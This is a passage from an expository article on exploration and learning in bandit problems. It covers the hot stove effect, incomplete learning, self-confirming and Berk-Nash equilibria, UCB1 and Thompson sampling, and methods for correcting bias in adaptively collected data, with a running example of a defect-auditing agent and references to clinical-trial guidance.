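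In Denrell's simulation, each Bayesian learner faces an option whose true average payoff is equally likely to be above or below zero. The learner sees two noisy payoffs, then takes ten more samples if it then expects a positive payoff but only one more if it expects a negative one. With fairly noisy payoffs, 57.7 per cent of learners ended up believing that their option's average payoff was below zero, although this was true of only half the options. A majority vote among such learners would therefore lean towards pessimism. The average belief across all learners was still correct, because the more numerous pessimists had less data and so held milder beliefs, while the optimists had more data and could hold stronger ones.

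This effect may explain some apparent prejudices. Denrell cites research that uses it to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. Someone who trusts a stranger learns whether the trust was justified, but someone who refuses usually doesn't.

### Even the best plan can stop early

A learner that plans ahead does better than one that follows the greedy rule without considering the future, but it can still settle on the wrong option.

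Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller that does not know how likely customers are to buy at each of a finite set of prices. The seller follows the best possible plan, giving up some profit now whenever the information gained is worth more than the lost profit. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, summarise Rothschild's finding that even this seller may never obtain complete information about demand.

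McLennan showed in 1984 that this result, which he called "incomplete learning", can also occur when there is a continuous range of prices to choose from rather than only a few. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, and later Aghion, Bolton, Harris and Jullien (1991) extended the analysis to much more general choices. Easley and Kiefer found that under general conditions an agent's beliefs always settle, but not necessarily on the truth. Learning everything is optimal only in some cases.

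The reason is discounting, which means giving later payoffs less weight than earlier ones. Suppose the uncertain option succeeds at a rate of either 0.6 or 0.3, and the learner thinks 0.6 has probability p. A try has an expected payoff of 0.3 + 0.3p, so it costs 0.2 − 0.3p compared with taking the safe 0.5. At best, one try would reveal the true rate immediately. With probability p, the learner would then gain 0.1 in every later round. If each round counts for δ times as much as the one before, all later rounds together are worth δ/(1 − δ) rounds today. Stopping is therefore certainly right if

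0.2 − 0.3p > 0.1p × δ/(1 − δ).

When δ is 0.9, the future counts as nine rounds, and the learner should stop if p is below one sixth. If it starts from even odds and its first three tries fail, p falls to 15.7 per cent. When the true rate is 0.6, this happens 6.4 per cent of the time, so an optimal learner abandons the better option at least that often. After it stops, it gets no new evidence, so p doesn't change and stopping remains the right decision in every later round.

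A more patient learner makes the mistake less often. When δ is 0.99, seven failures in a row are enough to justify stopping, and this happens with a probability of about 0.16 per cent. But as long as δ is below one, some run of bad luck will justify giving up. The optimal plan maximizes expected payoff given the learner's starting beliefs, which is a different goal from finding out the truth.

Researchers have disagreed about whether learning or earning reward matters more. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) describes three schools. One, founded by the mathematician Herbert Robbins, puts identifying the better option first and the reward lost in doing so second. The other two weigh learning against reward, and the weight depends on the discount factor or on how many rounds remain. An agent with a limited number of steps is in much the same position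 as one that discounts, since what it learns near the end can inform few later choices.

In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) study a version of this problem in which many short-lived learners share one record. Their examples include people who make several attempts at a task with an AI system and then share their experiences. Each learner sees everything its predecessors chose and received, then makes a fixed number of choices for its own benefit. It has some reason to explore, because an early try may improve its later choices. One might expect these small amounts of exploration to add up over thousands of learners.

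A rational learner stops when another try is no longer worthwhile for that learner, which can be too soon for the group. After enough bad results from the better option, trying it again is not worthwhile for anyone with only a few choices to make. Each new learner has the same record and reaches the same conclusion, so a long line of them can stay wrong indefinitely. For any fixed number of choices per learner, there is some chance that the group tries the better option only a finite number of times, and expected regret grows in proportion to time. The model assumes a small penalty for each try, so learners don't explore when they have nothing to gain.

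### When the data keep coming but carry no information

A learner can also get stuck while it keeps receiving new data. Harrison and colleagues show this using the example of a seller that knows demand follows one of two patterns. At price p, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under the first pattern and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second. The best price is 0.78 under the first and 1.33 under the second. The seller is greedy, meaning it always sets the price with the highest expected profit from the next customer.

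At a price of 1, half of all customers buy under either pattern, so neither a sale nor a refusal helps the seller tell which pattern is true. If the seller gives the second pattern a probability of two thirds, its expected demand at price p is 1 − 0.5p, and the best price is 1. The seller keeps charging 1 because the results never change its beliefs.

Harrison and colleagues prove that a seller's belief drifts towards two thirds and cannot jump over it, so a seller can get stuck there even if it starts elsewhere. Suppose the seller starts from even odds. If the second pattern is true, the probability it gives to that pattern always ends up at two thirds. If the first is true, that probability ends up either at two thirds or at zero, which is correct. A rational agent's expected future belief equals its present one, so the overall chance of ending at two thirds must be 0.5 divided by 2/3,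 or 75 per cent. Cases where the second pattern is true account for 50 of those 75 percentage points. The other 25 come from cases where the first pattern is true, which make up 50 per cent of the total, so the seller gets stuck in half of them. Once stuck, it loses 6 to 8 per cent of the profit it could have made from every later customer.

In another of their examples, with S-shaped demand curves, the seller avoids this trap because the greedy price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the belief changes, skipping the uninformative price of 0.95. The seller learns the truth quickly without trying to. In practice, though, a seller can't tell from a steady stream of sales whether it is still learning. Keskin and Zeevi (2018), in *On incomplete learning and certainty-equivalence control*, found a similar trap for an agent that treats its current best estimate as the truth.

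Escaping the trap costs little if the seller knows where it is. Harrison and colleagues tried forbidding all prices within 0.2 of the uninformative one. The total loss from not knowing demand then levelled off at about what a seller who knew demand would expect to earn from seven customers, some of whom would not buy. They also tried charging a test price of 0.5 whenever the belief came close to two thirds. With the best settings, the loss over 2,000 customers was only about four customers' expected profit. When they instead used the uninformative price as the test price, with the other settings unchanged, the loss was 144 customers' expected profit, because a test helps only if its likely result depends on which hypothesis is true.

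### Self-confirming equilibrium and lasting superstitions

Such learners end up in what game theorists call a self-confirming equilibrium. Each player does what is best given its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in the game as it is actually played, but they can be wrong about what would happen if play went differently. Players who repeat such an equilibrium never see anything that contradicts their beliefs (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*). A Nash equilibrium also requires players to be right about what would happen if they alone changed their behaviour.

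In *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003), Fudenberg and Levine asked which false beliefs would survive among rational people who are patient enough to experiment. Their example is a law of Hammurabi that made an accused man leap into the river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house, and if he survived, the accuser was put to death. The law relied on the belief that the river drowns the guilty and spares the innocent. Hammurabi could have done without accusers and trials by announcing that lightning strikes criminals.

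In their model, the lightning story would not last. Young people would commit a few crimes to see what happened, notice that lightning was no more likely to strike them than anyone else, and carry on. The belief about the river is much harder to test. An accuser could expose it by making a false accusation and surviving, but accusers only get to act after a crime, and crimes are rare because people fear the river. A young accuser who took the risk might wait years for another chance to use what he had learned. Even a patient and rational accuser therefore tells the truth, and nobody discovers that the river is equally dangerous to everyone.

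The false belief about lightning is one step off the path of play, since one person can test it by doing one thing differently. The belief about the river is two steps off, because somebody must commit a crime and then somebody else must lie about it. Fudenberg and Levine proved that, in a class of simple games, beliefs of the second kind can persist however patient the players are, although they acknowledge that real people also discover things by accident.

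The audit example from the start contains both kinds of error. The belief that login has few defects is one step off the path, and opening some login files would correct it. If the agent also wrongly believes that a certain testing tool doesn't work on login code, that belief is two steps off. While the agent avoids login, it has almost no reason to find out which tools work there, and a little exploration aimed at the first error could leave the second uncorrected.

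### Three ways to keep exploring

Calculating the best plan exactly is difficult. Jacko quotes the mathematician Peter Whittle, who recalled that the problem exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War. Computers can now solve larger cases than many researchers assume, according to Jacko, but most practical systems use simpler rules.

**A fixed share of random choices.** The agent follows the greedy rule most of the time and picks at random in, say, 5 per cent of rounds. No option's selection probability ever falls to zero, so every false belief will eventually meet some evidence. The trouble is how long this can take. Suppose the agent's favourite option succeeds 10 per cent of the time, and it has enough data to treat that figure as known. It wants to find out whether a neglected option is better, using a test with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of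 detecting a real difference. The number of tries it needs is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the neglected option's true rate and d is its distance from 10 per cent. If the true rate is 30 per cent, this comes to 41 tries. Even if every random choice goes to the neglected option, collecting 41 tries takes about 800 rounds. If the true rate is 11 per cent, the agent needs about 7,700 tries, which takes roughly 150,000 rounds. (Both waits double if half of the random choices fall on the favourite.) By then, it will have missed more than 1,400 successes by staying with the worse option.

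Under this rule, the agent also never stops exploring. If the neglected option is worse, the agent keeps choosing it in 5 per cent of rounds long after establishing that. It can reduce this share as data accumulate, but if it does so too quickly, the original problem returns.

An agent that follows **optimism under uncertainty** judges each option by the highest value that is still plausible given the data. The best-known version, UCB1 (short for "upper confidence bound"), adds a bonus of √(2 ln t / n) to an option's average, where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the agent has tried that option. Suppose the auditor has inspected 980 billing files, with a defect rate of 10 per cent, and only 20 login files, with a rate of 5 per cent. Billing scores 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22 and login scores 0.05 + 0.83 = 0.88, so the auditor inspects a login file next.

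This rule turns the hot stove effect to the agent's advantage. An agent that deliberately overestimates the options it knows little about will try them and find out when it is wrong. The bonus for a neglected option also keeps growing slowly, so no run of bad luck excludes it permanently. Banihashem and colleagues showed in a 2023 proof that this growth is necessary, because with a fixed amount of optimism, the chance of permanent failure shrinks exponentially as the optimism increases but never reaches zero, as in the table of imaginary successes. They also found that if all learners share their results, a small fraction of optimists can supply most of the exploration that the rest need.

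UCB1 explores heavily at first. If one option succeeds 30 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, UCB1 picks the worse one roughly 130 times in its first 1,000 choices, compared with at most 50 times for an agent that chooses at random 5 per cent of the time. Over 100,000 choices, however, UCB1 picks the worse option about 500 times and the other agent up to 5,000 times.

**Thompson sampling** is the oldest of the three and dates from a 1933 paper by the biostatistician William Thompson. In each round, the agent draws one possible success rate for every option from its posterior and chooses the option with the highest draw. It therefore chooses each option with the probability it currently assigns to that option being the best. In the first example, the greedy learner abandoned the uncertain option for good after one failure. A learner using Thompson sampling would still have a one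 in four chance of choosing that option in the next round. After three failures and no successes, the probability would be one in sixteen, and after ten it would be one in 2,048.

An agent using Thompson sampling explores an option less as evidence against it builds up, so it wastes little effort on clearly bad options. In the long run, its regret grows logarithmically, as UCB1's does. But the method depends entirely on the posterior, and an agent whose hypotheses do not include the truth may be confidently wrong about where to look.

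### When trying an option could do lasting harm

The guarantees for these rules concern total payoff over a long run. They assume that a bad choice loses at most one round's payoff and that the agent can choose freely again afterwards. Neither assumption holds if an option might kill a patient or delete the only copy of a database.

Repeated exploration makes even a small risk serious. An agent that needs 41 tries to detect a rate of 30 per cent, with a 1 per cent chance of irreversible damage each time, has a 34 per cent chance of causing that damage before it finishes. Optimism may be the worst of the three rules in this case, because it sends the agent towards whatever it knows least about. If the possible harm is great enough, a sensible agent avoids the option and accepts that its opinion of it may be wrong.

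Slivkins and colleagues also note that exploration can be wasteful and risky for the current user while mainly benefiting later users, which may be unfair. And an online shop can't make its customers try unpopular products. The conflict between current and later users is sharpest in medicine, the subject of Thompson's paper. Thompson argued that when patients' lives are at stake, doctors should let early results guide treatment, however few the results. Trials that do this give more patients the treatment that looks better so far. Jacko reports that such trials are becoming more common, mainly in cancer research, though people still argue about their merits.

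An agent can sometimes get the information without taking the risk, by experimenting on a copy or in a simulation, or by using records of what happened when others chose differently. Natural variety among cases can also make deliberate exploration unnecessary. If a doctor's patients differ enough, the treatment that looks best will vary from one patient to the next, so the doctor will gather evidence on several treatments without ever prescribing one that looks inferior. Slivkins and colleagues found that the greedy rule can succeed in this way, but only if the cases are diverse enough and a fairly simple formula links a patient's characteristics to the outcome.

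How much these dangers matter depends on what the agent is choosing. Opening another file or running another search usually takes a little time and changes nothing, so the auditor has no safety reason to avoid login. But running an untested command on a live system could do damage, so an agent may have a safety reason to avoid it.

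## How biased is self-chosen data, and can it be corrected?

People usually read an agent's results as an average for each option. When earlier results decide how much data each option gets, even a correctly calculated average tends to miss the true value, often in a predictable direction. Averaging seemed safe in the first version of the audit, where dividing each component's defects by the number of files opened brought both estimates close to the true rate of 10 per cent.

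### Why averages tend to come out low

Suppose the billing and login components both have a true defect rate of 10 per cent. The auditor opens 20 files in each, then 40 more in whichever has the higher defect rate so far, tossing a coin if they are level. Over many such audits, the estimates for billing and login each average 8.8 per cent. A component that starts with unusually many defects gets 40 more files, which pull its estimate back towards 10 per cent, but one that starts with unusually few gets no more files, so its estimate stays low.

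This is the hot stove effect again, and it also arises when the agent samples a disappointing option less without abandoning it. Denrell's learners took ten more samples if their first two payoffs looked good and one more if they looked bad. Suppose they rely on plain averages and the option's true average is zero. A first average of +1 is then expected to shrink to 1/6, but a first average of −1 only to −2/3. If the payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the expected final average is too low by 0.14.

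Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved a general version. Their theorem needs two conditions.

- **Exploit.** Hold fixed the results of all the other options and the number of times the agent has tried this one. If the agent would choose this option when its average is low, it would also choose it when its average is higher.
- **Independence of irrelevant options.** When the agent passes over an option, that option's past results have no influence on which of the others it chooses.

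If both conditions hold, the expected observed average of every option, at a time fixed in advance, is no higher than its true average. The two are equal only if the number of times the agent samples the option does not depend on that option's own results. The greedy rule, with or without a fixed share of random choices, meets both conditions, and so do common versions of optimism under uncertainty and Thompson sampling. With only two options, the first condition is enough.

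Their smallest example has three draws. Options A and B each succeed half the time. The agent tries each once, then tries the one that did better, choosing A if they tie. The first two draws have four equally likely results.

| First result of A and B | Third draw | A's expected average | B's expected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, success | A | 0.75 | 1 |
| Success, failure | A | 0.75 | 0 |
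| Failure, success | B | 0 | 0.75 |
| Failure, failure | A | 0.25 | 0 |
| Mean of the four | | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

If the agent had decided beforehand to give A the third draw, A's column would be 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, which averages 0.5. Only the third row differs. When the agent chooses as it goes, it doesn't try A again after the first failure in that row, but a second try would have raised A's score to 0.25 on average.

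In short experiments the bias can be large. Nie and colleagues simulated two options with true averages of 1 and 0.75 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. After 16 draws, the sample averages were too low by 0.25 to 0.32, depending on the algorithm, which is at least as much as the difference between the options. When 10 per cent of choices were random, the bias almost disappeared in long runs. Under the greedy rule, it was still 0.2 after 1,000 draws.

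### When the bias goes the other way

The theorem that self-chosen data tend to make an option look somewhat worse than it is applies to an option named in advance, at a time fixed in advance. In practice, people often stop when the results look good and then report the option that came out best. In *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) proved that either habit alone pushes averages up. They call it "misleading for practitioners" to conclude that every option is probably better than it looks.

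In the audit, the two components are equally defective, and each one's estimate averages 8.8 per cent. But whichever component gets the extra 40 inspections has an average estimate of 11.2 per cent, and the one the agent drops has an average of 6.3 per cent. A report on "the worse component" will therefore tend to overstate its defect rate.

Stopping at a high point can do more damage. Suppose an inspector opens login files one at a time, stops at the first defect and reports one defect divided by the number of files opened. When the true rate is 10 per cent, the reported rate averages 25.6 per cent. Shin and colleagues give one formula that covers both sampling and stopping:

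bias = −Cov(average, number of draws) / expected number of draws.

Under an exploiting rule, a high average brings more draws, so the covariance is positive and the bias negative. The inspector who stops at the first defect has a high average when there are few draws, so both signs reverse. The formula also shows that dividing total successes by total draws gives the right answer over many independent runs, while averaging each run's average does not. In the three-draw example, A gets 1.75 draws and 0.875 successes per run on average, and 0.875/1.75 is exactly one half.

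When an agent samples, stops and picks a winner adaptively, the net direction of the bias depends on the details. Shin and colleagues studied lil'UCB, a well-known algorithm for finding the best option that does all three, and showed that the average it reports for its chosen option is always too high in expectation. The option is therefore likely to perform worse in use than that average suggests.

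The earlier paper's theorem is correct, but their criticism applies to the lesson readers might take from it. Nie and colleagues also point out that the best-looking option's average is likely to exceed its true value. The gap between options matters more to a self-confirming loop than either bias alone, and the two biases tend to widen it by making the favoured option look better than it is and the neglected one worse.

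### Does a Bayesian need to care?

For a Bayesian, how the agent chose its data makes no difference to the posterior. Under any hypothesis, the probability of the full record is the product of the probabilities of each choice, given what the agent had seen so far, and of each result, given the option chosen. The choice probabilities are the same under every hypothesis, because the agent chose on the basis of its record and had no other access to the truth, so they cancel when Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities. The same applies to the rule for when to stop. An auditor who has found one defect in 20 login files should hold the same opinion of login whether a manager ordered exactly 20 inspections or the auditor lost interest after 20.

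Yet most of Denrell's Bayesian learners ended up pessimistic, and he proved that the same happens whenever payoffs and prior follow normal distributions and a better first impression leads to more samples. A simpler example shows how both statements can be true. Suppose an option is equally likely to be good or bad, and succeeds 80 per cent of the time if good and 20 per cent if bad. Each learner tries it once, stops after a failure, and tries it twice more after a success.

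| Results | Learners out of 100 | Belief that the option is good |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, then stops | 50 | 20% |
| Success, then two failures | 8 | 20% |
| Success, then one of each | 16 | 80% |
| Three successes | 26 | 98.5% |

The average belief is still 50 per cent, but 58 learners think their option is probably bad, when only 50 options are. None of them has reasoned badly. About 12 of the 58 pessimists have a good option, which matches the 20 per cent chance they allow for. Fewer than four of the 42 optimists have a bad one, because the optimists kept looking and most of the mistaken ones found out. The cancellation argument concerns what one learner should believe given its record, while Denrell's result concerns how many learners end up above or below the prior's average. "Underestimate" in his theorem means ending below that average, and a particular learner may do that and be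 right.

A Bayesian agent need not correct its posterior for how it chose its data, as long as its record is complete. If it logs only the files it found interesting, what appears in the log depends on the truth in a way the calculation leaves out, and the selection probabilities no longer cancel out of the posterior. A poor prior also persists for options the agent has hardly tried, because the posterior there is mostly the prior. This worries people who must rely on someone else's analysis, because over repeated experiments with the same true value, a Bayesian's 95 per cent interval may contain that value much less than 95 per cent of the time.

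Drug regulators now accept Bayesian analysis on terms that reflect this worry. In January 2026 the FDA, the American regulator, issued draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), on using Bayesian methods for a trial's main conclusion. As Ji (2026) reads it in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, the FDA expects companies to do much more than apply Bayes' rule correctly. They should also state their criteria for success, justify their priors and work out in advance, often by simulation, how the design would perform.

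### Holding data back and reweighting it

The simplest correction is to keep the data that guide the agent separate from the data used in the estimate. Each time the auditor picks a component, it opens two files, uses the first to decide where to look next and sets the second aside for the estimate. The results set aside never influence how many are collected, so their average is unbiased. The drawback is that the estimate uses only half the inspections.

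Inverse-probability weighting uses all the data, and the filter for police patrols was a version of it. It divides each result by the selection probability that the option had at that moment. If the agent makes T choices in all, the estimate for an option is

(1/T) × the sum of Y_t / e_t,

taken over the rounds t in which the agent chose it, where Y_t is the result and e_t the selection probability. An option with a selection probability of one in ten comes up a tenth of the time, and each result then counts ten times, so the expected total is what it would have been if the agent had chosen that option in every round.

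*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) uses a two-stage design that shows the effect. In the first half of the experiment, the agent picks between two options with equal probability. In the second half, it has a 90 per cent chance of picking the option that looks better. Suppose the auditor makes 200 inspections this way and login's true defect rate is 10 per cent. The table shows two runs, in which login starts with observed rates of 4 per cent and 16 per cent, equally far from the true rate. The second half is typical in both.

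| | Low start | High start | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half: defects / files | 2 / 50 | 8 / 50 | |
| Second half: defects / files | 1 / 10 | 9 / 90 | |
| Plain average | 5.0% | 12.1% | 8.6% |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 7.0% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

After the low start, the weighted estimate is (2/0.5 + 1/0.1)/200, or 7 per cent, which is still below the truth because weighting can't correct for an unlucky first sample. But weighting does stop the agent's reaction from making low starts count for more than high ones. The plain average gives the misleading first half five-sixths of the weight after a low start and little more than a third after a high one, while inverse-probability weighting always gives it half.

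The weighted estimate is noisier than the plain average because, after the low start, login's second-half result rests on ten files, each counted ten times. If none of those files contains a defect, which has about a one in three chance of happening, the weighted estimate falls from 7 to 2 per cent. If they contain two defects, it rises to 12 per cent. The plain average would move only between 3.3 and 6.7 per cent.

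Nie and colleagues compared corrections in short experiments of 8 to 40 draws, using mean squared error, which counts both bias and noise. When the agent made 10 per cent of its choices at random, two corrections did worse than the plain average, despite its bias. Holding data back produced 123 to 135 per cent of the plain average's error, and inverse-probability weighting produced 244 to 399 per cent. A third method, which they designed, produced 52 to 94 per cent. It estimates the true averages by finding the values that best explain the results given the whole sequence of choices, so the analyst must know the agent's exact rule, and the agent must add a certain kind of random noise to its choices from the start.

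### Adding a guess, and trusting some rounds less

Part of the noise in inverse-probability weighting comes from chance variation in how many observations are selected, and it remains even when the results don't vary. Suppose the auditor wants to estimate how long a login file takes to check, and every one takes exactly ten minutes. With a selection probability of 0.1, it would open ten login files on average in 100 rounds. If it happens to open 15, the weighted estimate is 15 minutes instead of ten.

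A doubly robust estimator removes most of this noise. In every round it starts from a guess m_t, made from earlier data only, and adds a correction when the agent actually looks:

score for the round = m_t + (Y_t − m_t)/e_t if the agent chose the option, and m_t if it did not.

The estimate is the average score. If the guess is ten minutes, all 15 corrections are zero and the answer is ten. If the guess is eight minutes, the answer is 8 + 15 × (2/0.1)/100, which is 11. A poor guess costs precision but introduces no bias, provided the selection probabilities are correct. (The name comes from studies where the analyst has to estimate those probabilities too. The method then works if either they or the guesses are right.)

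Removing the bias still doesn't give a reliable margin of error. Hadad and colleagues point out that an option that starts well gets plenty of data and so a precise estimate, while one that starts badly gets little data and an imprecise one. Over many experiments, the errors therefore mix narrow and wide distributions, producing more extreme errors than the bell curve on which the textbook 95 per cent interval is based.

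They solve this by giving some rounds less weight. The simplest version weights each round's score by the square root of the selection probability. A score based on a one-in-ten choice is much noisier than one based on an even choice, so it gets less than half the weight. For the two audits in the table, this method gives 5.9 per cent after the low start and 12.6 per cent after the high one, with a mean of 9.2. It brings back some bias, though less than in the plain average, and that bias fades as the experiment grows. But the total noise becomes predictable, and the bell curve is valid again.

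Hadad and colleagues tested this in simulated experiments with three options and up to 100,000 rounds, using a version of Thompson sampling that kept every selection probability above a slowly decreasing minimum. Confidence intervals around their weighted estimates contained the true value about as often as they should. Ordinary intervals around the plain average contained it much too rarely when the options were equal or nearly equal. The doubly robust estimator without the extra weights was unbiased but very imprecise.

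Statisticians are still extending these methods. According to *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026), many common bandit algorithms do not meet the stability conditions that standard intervals need, so researchers adjust the weights. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) gives guarantees for inverse-probability weighting and the doubly robust estimator, based on the agent's own randomisation. The estimator in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) measures how much better a policy learned from the agent's log is than the present policy. It gives later data less weight the more aggressively the agent was exploiting when it collected them. On simulated data and data generated from a real dataset, its intervals typically had the right coverage and were narrower than those of the alternatives.

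### Intervals that allow for stopping at any time

An ordinary 95 per cent interval is valid at one sample size chosen in advance. If an analyst checks the results five times, at equal intervals, and stops as soon as they look significant, the risk of a false alarm rises from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent. With unlimited checks, a false alarm is eventually certain.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, built so that all of them contain the truth at once with a probability of 95 per cent. The statisticians Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins developed the idea in the 1960s. Since the guarantee covers every sample size together, it doesn't matter how the agent arrived at the one it has. It may have stopped at a high point or abandoned the option after a bad start. For results between 0 and 1, one standard construction gives an interval that extends above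 and below the plain average by

√((n + 10) × ln(40(n + 10))) / 2n,

where n is the number of observations and 10 is a tuning constant fixed beforehand.

The auditor who always followed the higher defect rate abandoned login. After 980 billing files with a defect rate of 10 per cent, the confidence sequence gives an interval from about 5 to 15 per cent. After 20 login files with a rate of 5 per cent, the interval runs from zero to 41 per cent. More refined methods would narrow both intervals, but these data would still give no good reason to think login is cleaner. A confidence sequence doesn't supply the missing observations, but its wide interval shows how little data there is on login, which the 5 per cent average alone does not.

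Hadad and colleagues compared confidence sequences with their own weighted method and recommend either, depending on the case. The sequences are often wide and require some prior knowledge of the results, such as their upper and lower limits. But they don't need selection probabilities, so they work even for an agent that never randomises. The weighted method gives narrower intervals but is valid only at an end point set in advance. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) combines some advantages of both. Its intervals estimate how a different policy would have performed on the same cases. They are valid at any time, and in tests they were not much wider than intervals valid at a single time.

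### What drug regulators ask for

These corrections matter most directly in clinical trials, because a biased estimate can put a poor drug on the market. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators agree on common standards. It defines an adaptive design as one that allows changes based on interim results, provided those changes were planned before the trial started.

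The ICH draft covers all three of Shin and colleagues' sources of bias. Trials that can stop early for success tend to stop when the data are extreme, so their estimates may be biased. Picking the treatment with the largest interim effect leads to overestimating that effect on average, even if the choice was based on a different measure that predicts the main one. If a trial changes its sample size in response to the interim effect and the analysis ignores this, the risk of a false positive can more than double. ICH therefore expects companies to report estimates with little or no bias in the primary analysis, and to assess how variable those estimates are.

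ICH is most cautious about trials that send more patients to whichever treatment is doing better, mainly because patients or their care may change during the trial. Suppose a drug has no effect, but the recovery rate rises from 40 per cent in the first half of a trial to 60 per cent in the second. The first 100 patients are split evenly. The drug does slightly better by chance, so 90 of the next 100 receive it. On average, 74 of the 140 patients on the drug then recover, or 53 per cent, compared with 26 of the 60 on the control treatment, or 43 per cent. The drug appears to have a ten-point benefit only because a larger share of its patients were treated in the second half, when recovery was more common.

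Inverse-probability weighting corrects this too. It gives (20/0.5 + 54/0.9)/200 for the drug and (20/0.5 + 6/0.1)/200 for the control, both equal to 50 per cent. ICH mentions other approaches, such as changing the allocation only once or a few times and combining the stages with weights fixed in advance. It also warns that favouring one treatment may leave too few patients on another that is slightly less effective but safer. It discourages rules without randomness, such as repeating a treatment after each success and switching after each failure.

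### Where no correction works

Every weighting method requires that the agent had a real chance of choosing the neglected option. The next table shows what happens as that chance shrinks. It assumes 1,000 inspections, a constant probability of selecting login, a true defect rate of 10 per cent and inverse-probability weighting. The typical error is one standard deviation.

| Login's selection probability | Login files expected | Effect of one defect on the estimate | Typical error |
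|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 0.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 10% | 100 | 1 point | 3.1 points |
| 1% | 10 | 10 points | 10 points |
| 0.1% | 1 | 100 points | 32 points |
| 0 | 0 | none | no estimate possible |

At 0.1 per cent the method is still unbiased, but no single audit gives a usable answer. About nine audits in ten will put login's defect rate at zero and nearly all the rest will put it at 100 per cent, which averages out to the correct 10 per cent.

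Analysts can cap the largest weights, but this brings bias back. Hadad and colleagues' weights help only if the probability of selecting an option stays above a floor that falls more slowly than one divided by the number of rounds. The agent must therefore try poor options more often than it would if it cared only about its total payoff. The extra sampling can be modest. In their simulations with a clear winner, the worst of three options received only about 50 of 100,000 draws, and the intervals were still about right. But the agent has to do this sampling while it is collecting the data, and somebody has to record the selection probabilities at the time.

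Reweighting cannot correct for an option that the agent has no chance of choosing. Once the greedy auditor has stopped checking login, its records will be the same whether the remaining login files are all clean or half of them are defective, so no calculation on those records can distinguish the two cases. Giving the agent more time does not help. In *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019), Shin and colleagues describe an agent that tries an option once and then stays with it permanently, unless the first result is among the 5 per cent most extreme, in which case it never returns. The option's expected number of draws grows without limit, but in one run in twenty its average remains fixed at that single extreme result.

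The doubly robust estimator still produces a number in this situation. In every round where the agent does not look, the score is the guess, with no correction. If the agent never looks, the estimate is just its earlier belief averaged over all the rounds.

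## What happens when the agent cannot represent the truth?

Most of the learners so far had the truth among their hypotheses. The auditor who stopped checking the login files, for example, could still have learned their real defect rate by opening more of them. An agent with a misspecified model has no true hypothesis, so more data may only make it more confident in a false one. Exploration would eventually have corrected the earlier learners, but it can fail to correct this agent.

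### The least bad hypothesis

Suppose the auditor considers only two possible defect rates for login, 5 per cent and 20 per cent, when the true rate is 10 per cent. Both hypotheses are wrong, but Bayes' rule still divides all the probability between them. The one that gains is the one with the smaller Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, defined as

D = the sum over outcomes y of p(y) × ln(p(y)/q(y)),

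where p(y) is the true probability of an outcome and q(y) is its probability under the hypothesis. D is zero if the two always agree and positive otherwise.

For the 5 per cent hypothesis, D is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.95), or 0.021. For the 20 per cent hypothesis, it is 0.037. Each file the auditor opens raises the log-odds of the 5 per cent hypothesis (the logarithm of its odds against the other one) by the difference between these values, about 0.016 on average. After 500 files, the odds are typically about 3,000 to one. The auditor is then practically certain that the rate is 5 per cent, half the true rate, despite having applied Bayes' rule correctly.

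If outcomes are normally distributed around their average with a known spread, the agent ends up favoring the hypothesis whose predicted average is closest to the true one. But when an agent chooses its own observations, each hypothesis has a different divergence from the truth for each action, and its overall fit weights these divergences by how often the agent takes each action. The agent can therefore favor a hypothesis because it fits well for the actions the agent takes often.

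### Berk-Nash equilibrium

*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) turned this idea into a general account of the actions and beliefs such agents settle on. In this equilibrium, the agent's action is the best one given its belief, and its belief is the best available fit to the data that action produces. The equilibrium is named after John Nash and the statistician Robert Berk, who in 1966 studied what Bayesian beliefs converge to when every hypothesis is wrong. If the agent's hypotheses include the truth, the definition reduces to a self-confirming equilibrium. With a misspecified model, the agent can be wrong even about what it regularly observes.

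One of their examples is a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10. On average it sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price brings in 68 and the high price only 20. The monopolist assumes demand is a straight line, a − b × price. That assumption is harmless here, because a line can pass through any two points. But the monopolist considers only values of a between 33 and 40 and of b between 3 and 3.5, which excludes the line that fits, with a = 42 and b = 4.

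If the monopolist always charges 2, only one line it considers possible matches its sales, the one with a = 40 and b = 3. This line predicts sales of 10 at the high price, for a revenue of 100, so the monopolist switches. If it always charges 10, every line that matches its sales makes the low price look better, so it switches back. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which it charges 2 in 35 rounds out of 36 and believes that a = 40 and b = 10/3.

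| Price | Predicted sales | Average sales | Predicted revenue | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3 | 34 | 66.7 | 68 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 2 | 66.7 | 20 |

The belief is wrong at both prices, and the monopolist observes both. But its average revenue over all rounds is (35 × 68 + 20)/36, or 66.7, exactly what it expects. Checking only total revenue would therefore not reveal the error.

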